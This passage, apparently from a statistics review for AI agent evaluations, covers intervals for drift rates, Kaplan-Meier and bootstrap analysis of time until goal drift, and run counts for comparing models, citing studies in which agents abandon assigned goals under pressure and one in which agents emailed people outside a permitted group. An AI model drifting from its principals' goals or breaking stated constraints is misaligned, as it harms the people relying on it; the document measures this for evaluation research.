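If all scores are very close to 0 or 1, every threshold in between gives the same count. Otherwise, the choice of threshold can change the count a lot. Of the five invented runs, four count as drifting at a threshold of 0.2, one at 0.5 and none at 0.8.

Averaging over steps can also give an intermediate score to an agent that switches goals completely. If an agent in the goal-reversal test keeps its old portfolio for two quarters, then sells everything and follows the new goal perfectly for the other eight, its average is exactly 0.8. That is not above the threshold, so the run counts as a failure, but it would count as a success with a threshold of 0.7.

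An agent that puts all its new money into clean stocks but never sells its old holdings would also fail. With equal budgets and constant prices, its average would be 0.25. Menon and colleagues observed the same pattern, with the goals reversed, in several models that had taken over from GPT-4o-mini after a goal switch. With a threshold on purchases alone, such runs would count as successes.

Experimenters should therefore choose the threshold before they see the scores and report the count for one or two other thresholds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean is a better summary than a count, because a count at any threshold discards at least 36% of the information about the mean.

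### Four intervals for 2 drifting runs out of 10

The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, treats a share like any other mean:

share ± 1.96 × √[ share × (1 − share) ÷ n ],

where n is the number of runs. If 2 of 10 runs drift, this is 0.20 ± 0.25, so the lower limit is negative.

The Wilson interval uses the same approximation but calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed share. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share is at most 1.96 × √[ p × (1 − p) ÷ n ] away from p. For example, a true rate of 0.51 has a standard error of 0.158 with ten runs. The observed 0.20 is 1.96 standard errors below it, so 0.51 is the upper limit. Solving for both limits gives

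[ share + z²/2n ± z × √( share × (1 − share)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the approximation. If 2 of 10 runs drift, the upper limit is the drift rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 2 or fewer runs drifting, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 2 or more drifting. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that rate is, but is usually wider than necessary.

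The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the experimenter believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If every drift rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the updated distribution after 2 drifting and 8 clean runs is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 2 and 1 + 8. Its middle 95% is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior was right.

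| Method | 2 of 10 runs drift | 0 of 10 runs drift |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −5% to 45% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 6% to 51% | 0% to 28% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3% to 56% | 0% to 31% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 6% to 52% | 0.2% to 28% |

The last three methods roughly agree, and each gives an interval about 50 percentage points wide when 2 of 10 runs drift. The normal interval has a similar width in that case, but it is useless when no run drifts because its width is then zero.

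The same problem affects the error bars in the instruction-conflict test, where Menon and colleagues plot one standard error of the proportion. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs, so their bars have zero length. The Wilson interval for 10 of 10 runs is 72% to 100%.

With 15 runs per condition, Voroshilov's email results are still imprecise. When the constraints were stated, an email went to someone outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 52%. Without the constraints, this happened in 13 of 15 runs, with an interval of 62% to 96%. The intervals are far enough apart to show that stating the constraints helped, but the first is too wide to tell whether violations are occasional or happen in half of all runs.

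### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of answers for each rate and benchmark size, 80,000 in total. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

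The normal interval contained the true rate too rarely at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation with the same uniform spread of true rates gives coverage of about 77% for ten observations, 64% for five and 50% for three. Much of the shortfall comes from samples in which the answers are all right or all wrong, because the interval then has zero width.

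The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also performed badly. It has the same problem when all the results are identical, since resampling ten zeros always gives ten zeros. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended 95% coverage, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the distribution it assumed. In further simulations where that assumption was wrong, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal interval's.

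Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold, but argue that experimenters can't easily tell in advance how large a sample has to be, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

Later simulations largely support them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single share and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 observations. The results differ for comparisons of two models on the same questions, where an older non-Bayesian method did better than Bowyer's Bayesian one in the worst cases. For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends the t interval on the log-odds scale. However, these recommendations cover only 15 or more observations, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below that number, so they don't apply to experiments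 with five or ten runs.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for repeated agent runs and describes its coverage as close to nominal even with three runs. That description is too optimistic for rare events. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found coverage as low as 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%, and by symmetry coverage is the same at a true rate of 5%. Coverage can be lower still for rarer events. If a model drifts in 1.78% of runs, the Wilson interval from ten runs contains that rate only 84% of the time. It misses the rate whenever at least one run drifts, because its lower limit is then above 1.78%. These misses overstate the risk of drift, but experimenters who need guaranteed coverage should use the Clopper-Pearson interval.

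### When no run drifts

If a model drifts with probability p in each independent run, the chance of no drift in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs the limit is 26%, since a model with that drift rate would produce ten clean runs 5% of the time. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses when no events are observed, replaces 0.05 with 0.025, so its upper limit is higher. The one-sided limit is appropriate if the experimenters decided beforehand that they only wanted to know how high the drift rate could be.

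| Runs, none of which drifts | One-sided 95% upper limit | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 45% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

With 20 or more runs, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the one-sided limit. It takes 59 clean runs to get the limit below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%.

The same calculation can replace an error band of zero width. If all ten runs score exactly 0 at some step, the share of runs that would score above 0 is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Since no run can score above 1, the mean score can't exceed that share, so 0.26 is also an upper limit for the mean. This limit is very cautious because it allows for every drifting run scoring 1.

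Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through actions in 240 runs, 20 in each of 12 conditions. The conditions cover six lengths of the instrumental phase, from 2 to 64 steps, each with and without pressure afterwards. If all 240 runs are independent, the upper limit for the average drift rate over these conditions is 1.2%. For any one condition, the upper limit is 14%, because each has only 20 runs. The two limits are compatible, since a rate of 14% in the hardest condition and zero in the other 11 would average 1.2%.

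But the 20 runs of each condition share one history, so they are independent only if we treat that history as fixed. If the history completely determined whether the agent drifted, the 240 runs would count as at most 12 observations, with an upper limit of 22%. Each condition alone would count as one observation, with an upper limit of 95%.

The history affects the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes drifted through actions when it continued histories generated by GPT-4o mini, but never when it continued its own. Since the GPT-4o mini histories came from a different model, they don't show how much Claude's own histories would vary.

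Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how ignoring shared sources can affect confidence intervals, using math problems generated from templates. Each template produces many versions of one problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the interval was about as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu notes that with one source per group, no method can estimate the variation between sources from that sample alone. Each of Arike's conditions has only one source, so only additional histories could show how much the 1.2% understates the uncertainty.

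The 240 clean runs also cover only one kind of drift. In the hardest conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed slight drift through inaction by not selling all of its misaligned stocks.

### A bias that more runs do not remove

Arike and colleagues set negative differences between baseline and pressured runs to zero before averaging. If pressure has no effect, random variation makes the difference positive in about half of the pairs and negative in the rest. With the negative differences set to zero, nothing cancels out the positive ones in the average.

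For normally distributed differences with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the average score after this step is

s ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × s.

If s is 0.10, a model that pressure doesn't affect gets an average drift score of 0.04. In a typical experiment with 20 pairs, the t interval would be about 0.01 to 0.07. This interval excludes zero, so the experimenters would conclude that the model drifts. More runs would narrow the interval around 0.04 and make the false conclusion look more certain.

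The bias also makes inconsistent models look worse. Two models that are equally unaffected by pressure would score 0.02 and 0.08 if their values of s were 0.05 and 0.20. As real drift increases, the bias shrinks, because fewer differences are negative:

| True average difference | Expected score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.70 s | 0.20 s |
| 1 s | 1.08 s | 0.08 s |
| 2 s | 2.01 s | 0.01 s |

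The bias therefore hardly affects the scores of 0.51 to 0.93 under the weak profit prompt, unless the differences between pairs varied enormously. It matters more for scores near zero, which the team uses as evidence that a model is robust.

The size of the bias in real data depends on the baseline. If the baseline agent always invests all its money correctly, the difference can't be negative and the procedure changes nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 zeros suggest that its results contain little of this noise, because otherwise some of the differences would have been positive by chance.

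Experimenters can avoid the bias by averaging the differences with their signs and reporting the result even if it is negative. If they want a score that can't be negative, they can replace a negative average with zero. The bias for an unaffected model is then 0.4 × s ÷ √n, which is 0.09 × s with 20 pairs and approaches zero as the number of pairs grows.

The cutoff also makes it harder to interpret the significance tests comparing the weak and strong system prompts. Arike and colleagues report p < 0.05 in all eight comparisons but don't name the test in the main text or the appendices, so readers can't check whether it assumes normally distributed scores or whether they corrected for the number of comparisons. This hardly matters where the score fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero, since any reasonable test would detect such a change with 20 runs per prompt. It could matter for the emissions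 goal, where the weak-prompt scores were only 0.25 to 0.37. The bias is unlikely to have created these differences. If the noise was similar under both prompts, the bias raised the near-zero strong-prompt scores more than the weak-prompt scores, which made the gap look smaller.

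## Bootstrap intervals for the time until drift

A drift rate treats a run that drifts at step 2 the same as one that drifts at step 29. The time until drift distinguishes them, but it needs a more exact definition, and experimenters can't observe it in runs that end without drift.

### When exactly a run drifts

The simplest rule dates drift to the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold, such as the 0.2 in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, so a single slip can trigger it. Suppose an agent that still pursues its goal exceeds the threshold on 2% of steps, independently, because it misreads a table. A 30-step run then has a 45% chance of a false alarm, and a 500-step run is almost certain to have one. If the rule requires three such steps in a row, the chance of a false alarm in 500 steps falls to about 0.4%. Real slips tend to cluster, so the chance is higher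 in practice.

The scoring formula can undermine such a rule. Menon and colleagues carry the last value forward in quarters without investments, so one bad quarter can count as two in a row unless the rule skips those quarters. Arike and colleagues use a cumulative score, which can react too slowly. If an agent invests perfectly for 20 quarters and then buys only misaligned stocks, with equal budgets and no sales, its cumulative drift doesn't pass 0.5 until after quarter 40, so a 30-step run would end before the agent counted as drifting.

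If drift is defined as three bad scores in a row, the time-to-drift is the step with the first of the three. In a 30-step run, a complete sequence can start no later than step 28. A run without one is therefore censored at step 28, because bad scores at steps 29 and 30 might have continued if the run had been longer.

Agents can also recover from drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift as the step from which an agent's actions no longer follow any faithful way of doing the task. It notes that the agent may then return to the task for a while, for instance by accidentally querying a correct tool, before drifting again.

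The agent in the earlier example, which bought misaligned stocks for 10 quarters and sold them all in quarter 11, has a time-to-drift of 1 if the first bad step counts as drift. If drift has to last until the end of the run, the agent never drifts, but that result depends on when the experimenters stop. If they had stopped after 10 quarters, the same agent would count as permanently drifted from step 1. It is safer to use the first bad step and report separately how much of the remaining run the agent spent in drift.

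### Why censored runs need special treatment

An analyst who wants the average time-to-drift might drop the runs that never drifted, or count them as having drifted at the horizon. Neither method estimates the true mean. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026), which concerns programs that detect sudden changes in data, explains that dropping censored cases discards the time they are known to have survived, while counting them as events at the horizon underestimates survival.

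Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of drifting at each step, so that it takes 50 steps on average. With an unlimited number of runs, the two methods would give these results:

| Horizon | Mean after dropping censored runs | Mean if censored runs count as drifting at the horizon | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 14.0 | 22.7 | 50 |
| 60 steps | 24.6 | 35.1 | 50 |

More runs only bring the two averages closer to the wrong values. Both also change with the horizon, even for the same agent. No other method can recover the 50 from 30-step runs without an assumption about what happens after step 30.

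Censoring at a fixed horizon doesn't itself cause bias, because the experimenters chose the horizon independently of the agent's behavior. For example, *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) follows conversations for eight turns and censors those in which the model hasn't given up its correct answer by then. When a run ends early, the risk of bias depends on why it ended. If a server fails, the run is censored at that step and causes no bias. But if agents that are about to drift tend to go bankrupt first, bankruptcy removes the runs most likely to drift, and the remaining runs make the model look steadier than it is.

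### Median, restricted mean and share surviving

The Kaplan-Meier curve, the standard tool for censored times, estimates the share of runs that haven't drifted by each step. At every step where a run drifts, the curve's new value is its previous value times the fraction of runs still under observation that didn't drift at that step. In an invented example, six runs have a horizon of 30 steps. Three drift, at steps 5, 12 and 20. One stops at step 15 because a server fails, and two reach the horizon without drifting.

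| Step | Runs under observation | Runs that drift | Fraction that continues | Estimated share without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44% |

The run with the server failure counts among the observed runs at steps 5 and 12 but not at step 20, so it contributes only its 15 clean steps.

Analysts can take three summaries from this curve. One is the median, the first step at which the share falls to 50% or less, which is step 20 here. It doesn't depend on later steps, but it is undefined if the curve stays above 50%.

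The restricted mean is the average number of drift-free steps up to the horizon, which equals the area under the curve. Here it is 5 × 1 + 7 × 0.833 + 8 × 0.667 + 10 × 0.444 = 20.6 steps. It always exists, but it is meaningful only with its horizon. If no run ends early, it equals the mean with censored runs counted as 30 steps. That mean is a correct estimate of the restricted mean, even though it is a poor estimate of the true mean time-to-drift.

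The third summary is the share of runs surviving to a chosen step, such as 44% at step 25. It is the easiest to explain and the best choice if a company plans to stop or reset its agent after a fixed number of steps. It does not reflect whether the other runs drifted at step 2 or step 24.

The marshmallow experiment shows how easily these summaries get mixed up. Bogdanov and colleagues report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps out of 20 and a median of 17. This can't be the Kaplan-Meier median, because 82% of the agents never lapsed and the curve never comes near 50%. The paper describes it as the median among agents that did lapse, but that contradicts the restricted mean. The 82% that lasted all 20 steps already account for 16.5 steps of the mean, which leaves nothing for the agents that lapsed. Even if the team ended the curve at step 19 (it numbers the steps from 0), the agents that lapsed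 would have lasted only 4.6 steps on average, whereas a median of 17 requires an average of at least 8.5. The reported median is probably an average of the medians from many experimental conditions, most of which had no true median.

All three summaries need intervals. For the curve itself, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses Greenwood's formula, which estimates the variance of the surviving share as

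share² × sum of [ drifting runs ÷ (observed runs × runs that continue) ],

with one term for each step at which a run drifted. For the six runs at step 12, this gives 67% ± 38 percentage points, so the upper limit is 104%. When no run ends early, this is the normal interval for a share, so the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is better. The median and the restricted mean have no equally simple interval for small samples, which is why analysts often use the bootstrap.

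### Redrawing whole runs

The bootstrap treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the model could produce. Drawing new samples from them shows how much a summary changes from sample to sample:

1. Write one record per run, with the last step observed and a mark for "drifted" or "censored".
2. Draw as many records as there are runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
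3. Recompute the Kaplan-Meier curve and the chosen summary from the drawn records.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of a 95% interval.

When the program resamples the times, each one keeps its label as observed or censored. If a resample has no median, the program should record a value beyond the horizon. Discarding such resamples would repeat the mistake of dropping censored runs, because they are the ones in which the agent went longest without drifting.

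Resampling individual steps would distort the time until drift, because that time depends on the order of the steps. Suppose an agent behaves well for 20 steps and badly for the last 10, so it drifts at step 21. If we draw 30 steps at random with replacement from this run, about a third will be bad, and the first bad one will come at about step 3 on average.

Some analyses of drift times use one row of data per step, for example to test whether a certain kind of message raises the risk of drift at that step. These analyses need clustered standard errors. Li and colleagues cluster theirs by conversation, which corresponds to clustering by run.

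### When runs share a prompt

If several runs share a prompt, the program should redraw prompts, each with all its runs. It should also keep together runs that start from the same history or influence each other. In half of the marshmallow conditions, agents saw what their peers had done, so the program would redraw whole groups of agents there.

A well-known precedent is the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It isn't a survival time, but the data have a similar structure. As of March 2026, METR (2026) used about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, typically with eight attempts at each task. The bootstrap redraws families, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. For every sample, METR recalculates the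 weights, which reduce the influence of large families, and fits a new curve of success against task length, separately for each model.

The resulting intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, which a bootstrap over attempts alone would not have captured.

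With few prompts, the estimated standard error depends noticeably on which levels the program redraws. In the earlier illustration with five prompts and four runs each, the true standard error was 0.063. Redrawing only whole prompts would give about 0.057, because five prompts understate the variation between prompts. Redrawing prompts and then runs within them would give about 0.069, because the prompt averages already include the randomness of their runs and redrawing the runs adds it again. With 80 families, the understatement almost disappears, and the double counting probably makes METR's intervals slightly too wide.

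A bootstrap interval covers only the sources of uncertainty that the bootstrap resamples. METR treats the human working time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times makes the intervals 14% wider. In a drift experiment, the ordinary bootstrap over runs covers the variation between prompts and environment seeds only if each run has its own prompt and seed.

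### Three companies per model

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) recorded how long agents survive as head of a simulated software company. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 simulated days, it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Each model had three runs, and Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in fees by itself.

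Bankruptcy is only an analogue of drift, since an agent can go bankrupt while still trying to make money, or stay solvent after abandoning that goal. But times until bankruptcy have the same form as times until drift, with a horizon of 500 days and a censored run for every company that survives. Bankruptcy also needs no threshold and can't be reversed, which avoids the problems of defining when drift occurs.

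The published averages are restricted means, since surviving companies count as 500 days. Together with the number of bankruptcies, they reveal the individual runs:

| Model | Published mean ± standard deviation | Bankruptcies | Implied days of survival | Standard deviation with n − 1 | 95% percentile interval for the restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 461.7 ± 54.2 | 1 of 3 | 500, 500, 385 | 66.4 | 385 to 500 |
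| GPT-5.6 Sol | 294.0 ± 145.7 | 2 of 3 | 500, about 191, about 191 | 178.4 | 191 to 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 378.0 ± 172.5 | 1 of 3 | 500, 500, 134 | 211.3 | 134 to 500 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 500.0 ± 0.0 | 0 of 3 | 500, 500, 500 | 0 | 500 to 500 |

For Claude Fable 5, the mean implies that the three companies survived a total of 1,385 days. Two survived 500 days each, so the third lasted 385. The squared differences from the mean add up to 8,817. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives the published standard deviation of 54.2, whereas dividing by 2 gives 66.4. Chen and colleagues therefore divided by n, which describes the spread of these three runs. Estimating the spread of further runs requires dividing by n − 1, which gives a result 22% larger when there are three runs.

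GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankrupt companies lasted 382 days in total. The published standard deviation is only possible if each failed within six days of day 191, which fits the paper's remark that both went bankrupt around day 190.

Each model's percentile interval runs from its worst run to its best, as it would with any three runs. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement, and one of them draws the worst run three times. Its probability is 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit is always the worst run. By the same argument, the upper limit is always the best run.

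With three runs, an interval from the worst result to the best contains the true mean only 75% of the time if the distribution is symmetric, and less often if most runs end the same way. All three Qwen 3.7 Max runs survived, so the interval has zero width, but three survivals are compatible with a bankruptcy rate of up to 71%.

The width of the t interval reflects the uncertainty better, but the interval has impossible limits. It runs from 297 to 627 days for Claude Fable 5 and from −149 to 737 days for GPT-5.6 Sol. No analysis of three runs can do much better without strong assumptions.

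All runs used environment seed 42, and the parts of the simulation have separate random generators, which keeps the market similar from run to run. Even a perfect interval would therefore describe only how a model performs in this one market.

### What the bootstrap can't do with few runs

Ignoring the order of the draws, three runs allow only 10 distinct bootstrap samples, five allow 126, and ten allow 92,378. Resampling 10,000 times instead of 1,000 makes the percentiles more exact but doesn't increase the number of possible samples.

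The bootstrap also divides by n, as Chen and colleagues did, so its standard errors are too small by 18% with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten. Its percentiles, unlike those of the t distribution, don't allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. For the mean of roughly normal data, a nominal 95% percentile interval covers the true mean about 85% of the time with five runs and 90% with ten, similar to intervals based on the uncorrected clustered standard error.

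Medians cause a different problem. If one of five runs is censored, 5.8% of the bootstrap samples contain that run at least three times and have no median within the horizon. This is more than 2.5%, so the upper limit of the interval lies beyond the horizon. The upper limit is finite only if all five runs drift, or at least eight when there are ten runs.

An interval such as "step 12 to beyond step 30" is still useful because it excludes a median before step 12. If drift is rare, the restricted mean or the share of runs that have not drifted is a better summary. A longer horizon can also help if the agent eventually drifts.

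METR had a similar problem with tasks rather than steps. In May 2026, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Resampling tasks can't show how a model would perform on longer tasks that the suite doesn't contain.

### Bias-corrected bootstraps and the range of five runs

Bias-corrected versions of the bootstrap use different percentiles. If the share of bootstrap results below the original estimate isn't 50%, the basic version shifts both percentiles to compensate. The accelerated version (BCa) also corrects for a standard error that changes with the size of the estimate. It measures this change by recalculating the estimate with each run left out in turn.

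Both versions assume that some transformation of the scale would make the estimate roughly normal. They can help with skewed drift times when there are perhaps 20 runs or more. With three or five runs they help little, because every bootstrap mean still lies between the worst and the best run. They also work poorly for medians, because the bootstrap median takes only a few distinct values.

The median time until drift has an exact confidence interval that needs no resampling. Each independent run has a 50% chance of drifting before the true median. The median lies outside the range of five runs only if all five drift before it or all five drift after it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. The range from the shortest to the longest of the five times is therefore a 93.75% confidence interval for the median.

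| Runs | Coverage of the range as an interval for the median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 93.75% |
| 6 | 96.9% |

The range from the shortest to the longest of five drift times has a 93.75% chance of containing the true median, whatever the distribution of drift times, although ties can make the coverage slightly higher. This requires only that the runs are independent and continue until they drift. If the longest run is censored, the lower limit remains valid but the upper limit is unknown. With five runs, the percentile bootstrap for the median gives the same range, so its coverage is also 93.75%, much better than its coverage for the mean.

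### Intervals under a constant hazard

The hazard is the probability that a run drifts at a given step if it hasn't drifted before. If the hazard is the same at every step, we can learn more from a few runs. The mean time-to-drift is then one divided by the hazard, and we can estimate it by dividing the total number of observed steps by the number of drifts.

Suppose five invented runs drift at steps 6, 11, 18, 25 and 40. They contain 100 steps and 5 drifts, so the estimated mean is 20 steps. If steps are short compared with the drift times, the exact 95% interval is

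2 × total steps ÷ upper χ² value to 2 × total steps ÷ lower χ² value,

where the two values cut off 2.5% at each end of a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as drifts. For five drifts they are 20.48 and 3.25, which gives an interval of 10 to 62 steps. The corresponding interval for the median is 7 to 43 steps, hardly different from the range of 6 to 40 that needs no assumption about the hazard.

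The relative width of this interval depends only on the number of drifts, which also limits a comparison between two models. With ten drifts, the interval would extend from 0.59 to 2.1 times the estimate, however many steps the runs contain.

The formula is exact when the experimenters follow every run until it drifts. If they stop the runs at a fixed horizon, they can instead calculate the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of runs that drift and convert its limits into hazards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 bankruptcies in 3 runs give an interval of 9% to 99% for the share of runs that go bankrupt within 500 days. Under a constant hazard, the mean survival time would be between 105 and about 5,000 days.

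If no run drifts and we assume a constant hazard, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the hazard is 1 − 0.05^(1/total steps). For ten clean runs of 30 steps, this is 1.0% per step. The corresponding upper limit for the drift rate over 30 steps is 26%, the same as without the assumption. Assuming a constant hazard lets us extrapolate to longer runs, but the result may not be encouraging, since up to 95% of 300-step runs could drift.

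Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies were at most 12 days apart. Two random times within the 500 days would be that close only about 5% of the time, so the bankruptcies may have had a common cause at that stage of the simulation.

The marshmallow data provide much stronger evidence. Among all agents, 6.2% lapsed at the first step and 17.6% within 20 steps. A constant hazard of about 1% per step would produce the 17.6%, so the risk at the first step was more than six times as high. An experimenter who measured only the first step and assumed a constant risk would have predicted that 72% of the agents would lapse within 20 steps.

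Part of this decline comes from mixing different agents. If some models or prompts have a high hazard and others a low one, the high-hazard runs tend to drift first, and the runs that remain are increasingly low-hazard ones. The overall hazard then falls even if each agent's hazard is constant. Bogdanov and colleagues found that telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of lapsing by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult, so the pooled data do contain such a mixture. The models also differed in when they failed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a high one at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run. For Llama and Devstral, a short pilot would miss the second peak and make long runs look safer than they are.

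## How many runs it takes to tell two models apart

The difference between two models' mean drift scores includes random error from both sets of runs. If each mean has a standard error of 0.05, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07. Experimenters may therefore have enough runs to estimate each model's drift fairly well but too few to tell which model drifts more. They can calculate in advance how many runs they need, but they first have to decide which mistakes they are willing to risk.

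A false positive is a significant difference between two models that behave alike. A valid test at the 5% level gives a false positive in at most 5% of comparisons between such models, whether each model has five runs or five hundred. Power, the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size, does depend on the number of runs. Most plans aim for 80% power, which means missing a real difference of that size one time in five.

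The difference an experiment is designed to detect should be the smallest one that would change a decision. Suppose a fund would pay for a more expensive model only if it lowered the drift rate by at least 20 percentage points. The experiment then has to detect a difference of 20 points, but it can miss a difference of 5. Without a minimum difference, nobody can say how many runs are enough, because two models nearly always differ a little and a large enough experiment would show it.

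### Mean drift scores

Suppose each model has n independent runs, and the standard deviation of single-run scores is s₁ for one model and s₂ for the other. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is √[(s₁² + s₂²) ÷ n].

The test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

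runs per arm = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ gap².

If both arms have the same variance, the number of runs needed per arm is 15.7 × variance ÷ gap². Most people round the 15.7 to 16. With a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting a gap of 0.20 takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 63. For 90% power, the factor is 21 instead of 15.7.

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but experimenters usually estimate it from the same runs and use a t test, which typically takes one more run per arm. The next table shows, for each number of runs, the smallest gap that a t test detects with 80% power.

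| Runs per arm | Detectable gap, in standard deviations | Detectable gap if the standard deviation is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

These counts assume independent runs. If every four runs share a prompt and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so a comparison that would need 63 runs per arm needs about 100. Testing both models on the same prompts can offset some of this increase.

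The standard deviation is the least reliable input to such a plan. If it comes from a pilot of five runs, its 95% confidence interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the scores are normally distributed. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a pilot that suggests 63 runs per arm is consistent with a true requirement of 23 to 520.

### Nine rounds for two points

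Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to their coding benchmark. They used the smallest, median and largest standard deviation they had measured between rounds, where one round is a pass through all 500 tasks. These are the rounds per arm for 80% power at the 5% level:

| Improvement to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
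| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine rounds are 4,500 agent runs per arm, and 36 rounds are 18,000. A stricter test requires more rounds. At the 1% level, detecting a 2-point difference with the median standard deviation takes 14 rounds.

The entries of one round assume that the standard deviation is already known. If it is 1.5 points, the difference between two single rounds has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a true gap of 10 points would almost always stand out. But one round per agent gives no information about the spread, so a t test is impossible. Experimenters who rely on these entries have to take the standard deviation from other agents, and it varied by a factor of 2.6 across the 12 configurations in the study.

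The entries of two rounds are also too low if you have to estimate the standard deviation from the new data. For a 5-point gap and a standard deviation of 1.5, a t test with two rounds per arm has about 45% power, not 80%. Three rounds per arm raise it to 86%.

### Rankings from three runs

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often a small comparison picks the wrong winner. For pairs of agents running on the same model, they compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one agent with the average of every such set from the other. The agent with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, while a coin toss would pick the wrong agent 50% of the time.

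They then used the rule of 16 × variance ÷ gap² to estimate how many runs it would take to detect the differences they had observed:

| Observed difference | Gap in AUC | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Widest gap between two agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Widest gap between two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

Choosing between two agents takes fewer runs than demonstrating a difference between them. A team that picks the agent with the better average will be right 90% of the time with about 3.3 × variance ÷ gap² runs per arm, a fifth of the usual number. This reduces the 39 runs to 8 and the 113 to 23. The method is reasonable when a wrong choice between two nearly equal agents would do little harm, but it does not justify publishing a ranking.

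### Why observed gaps flatter the plan

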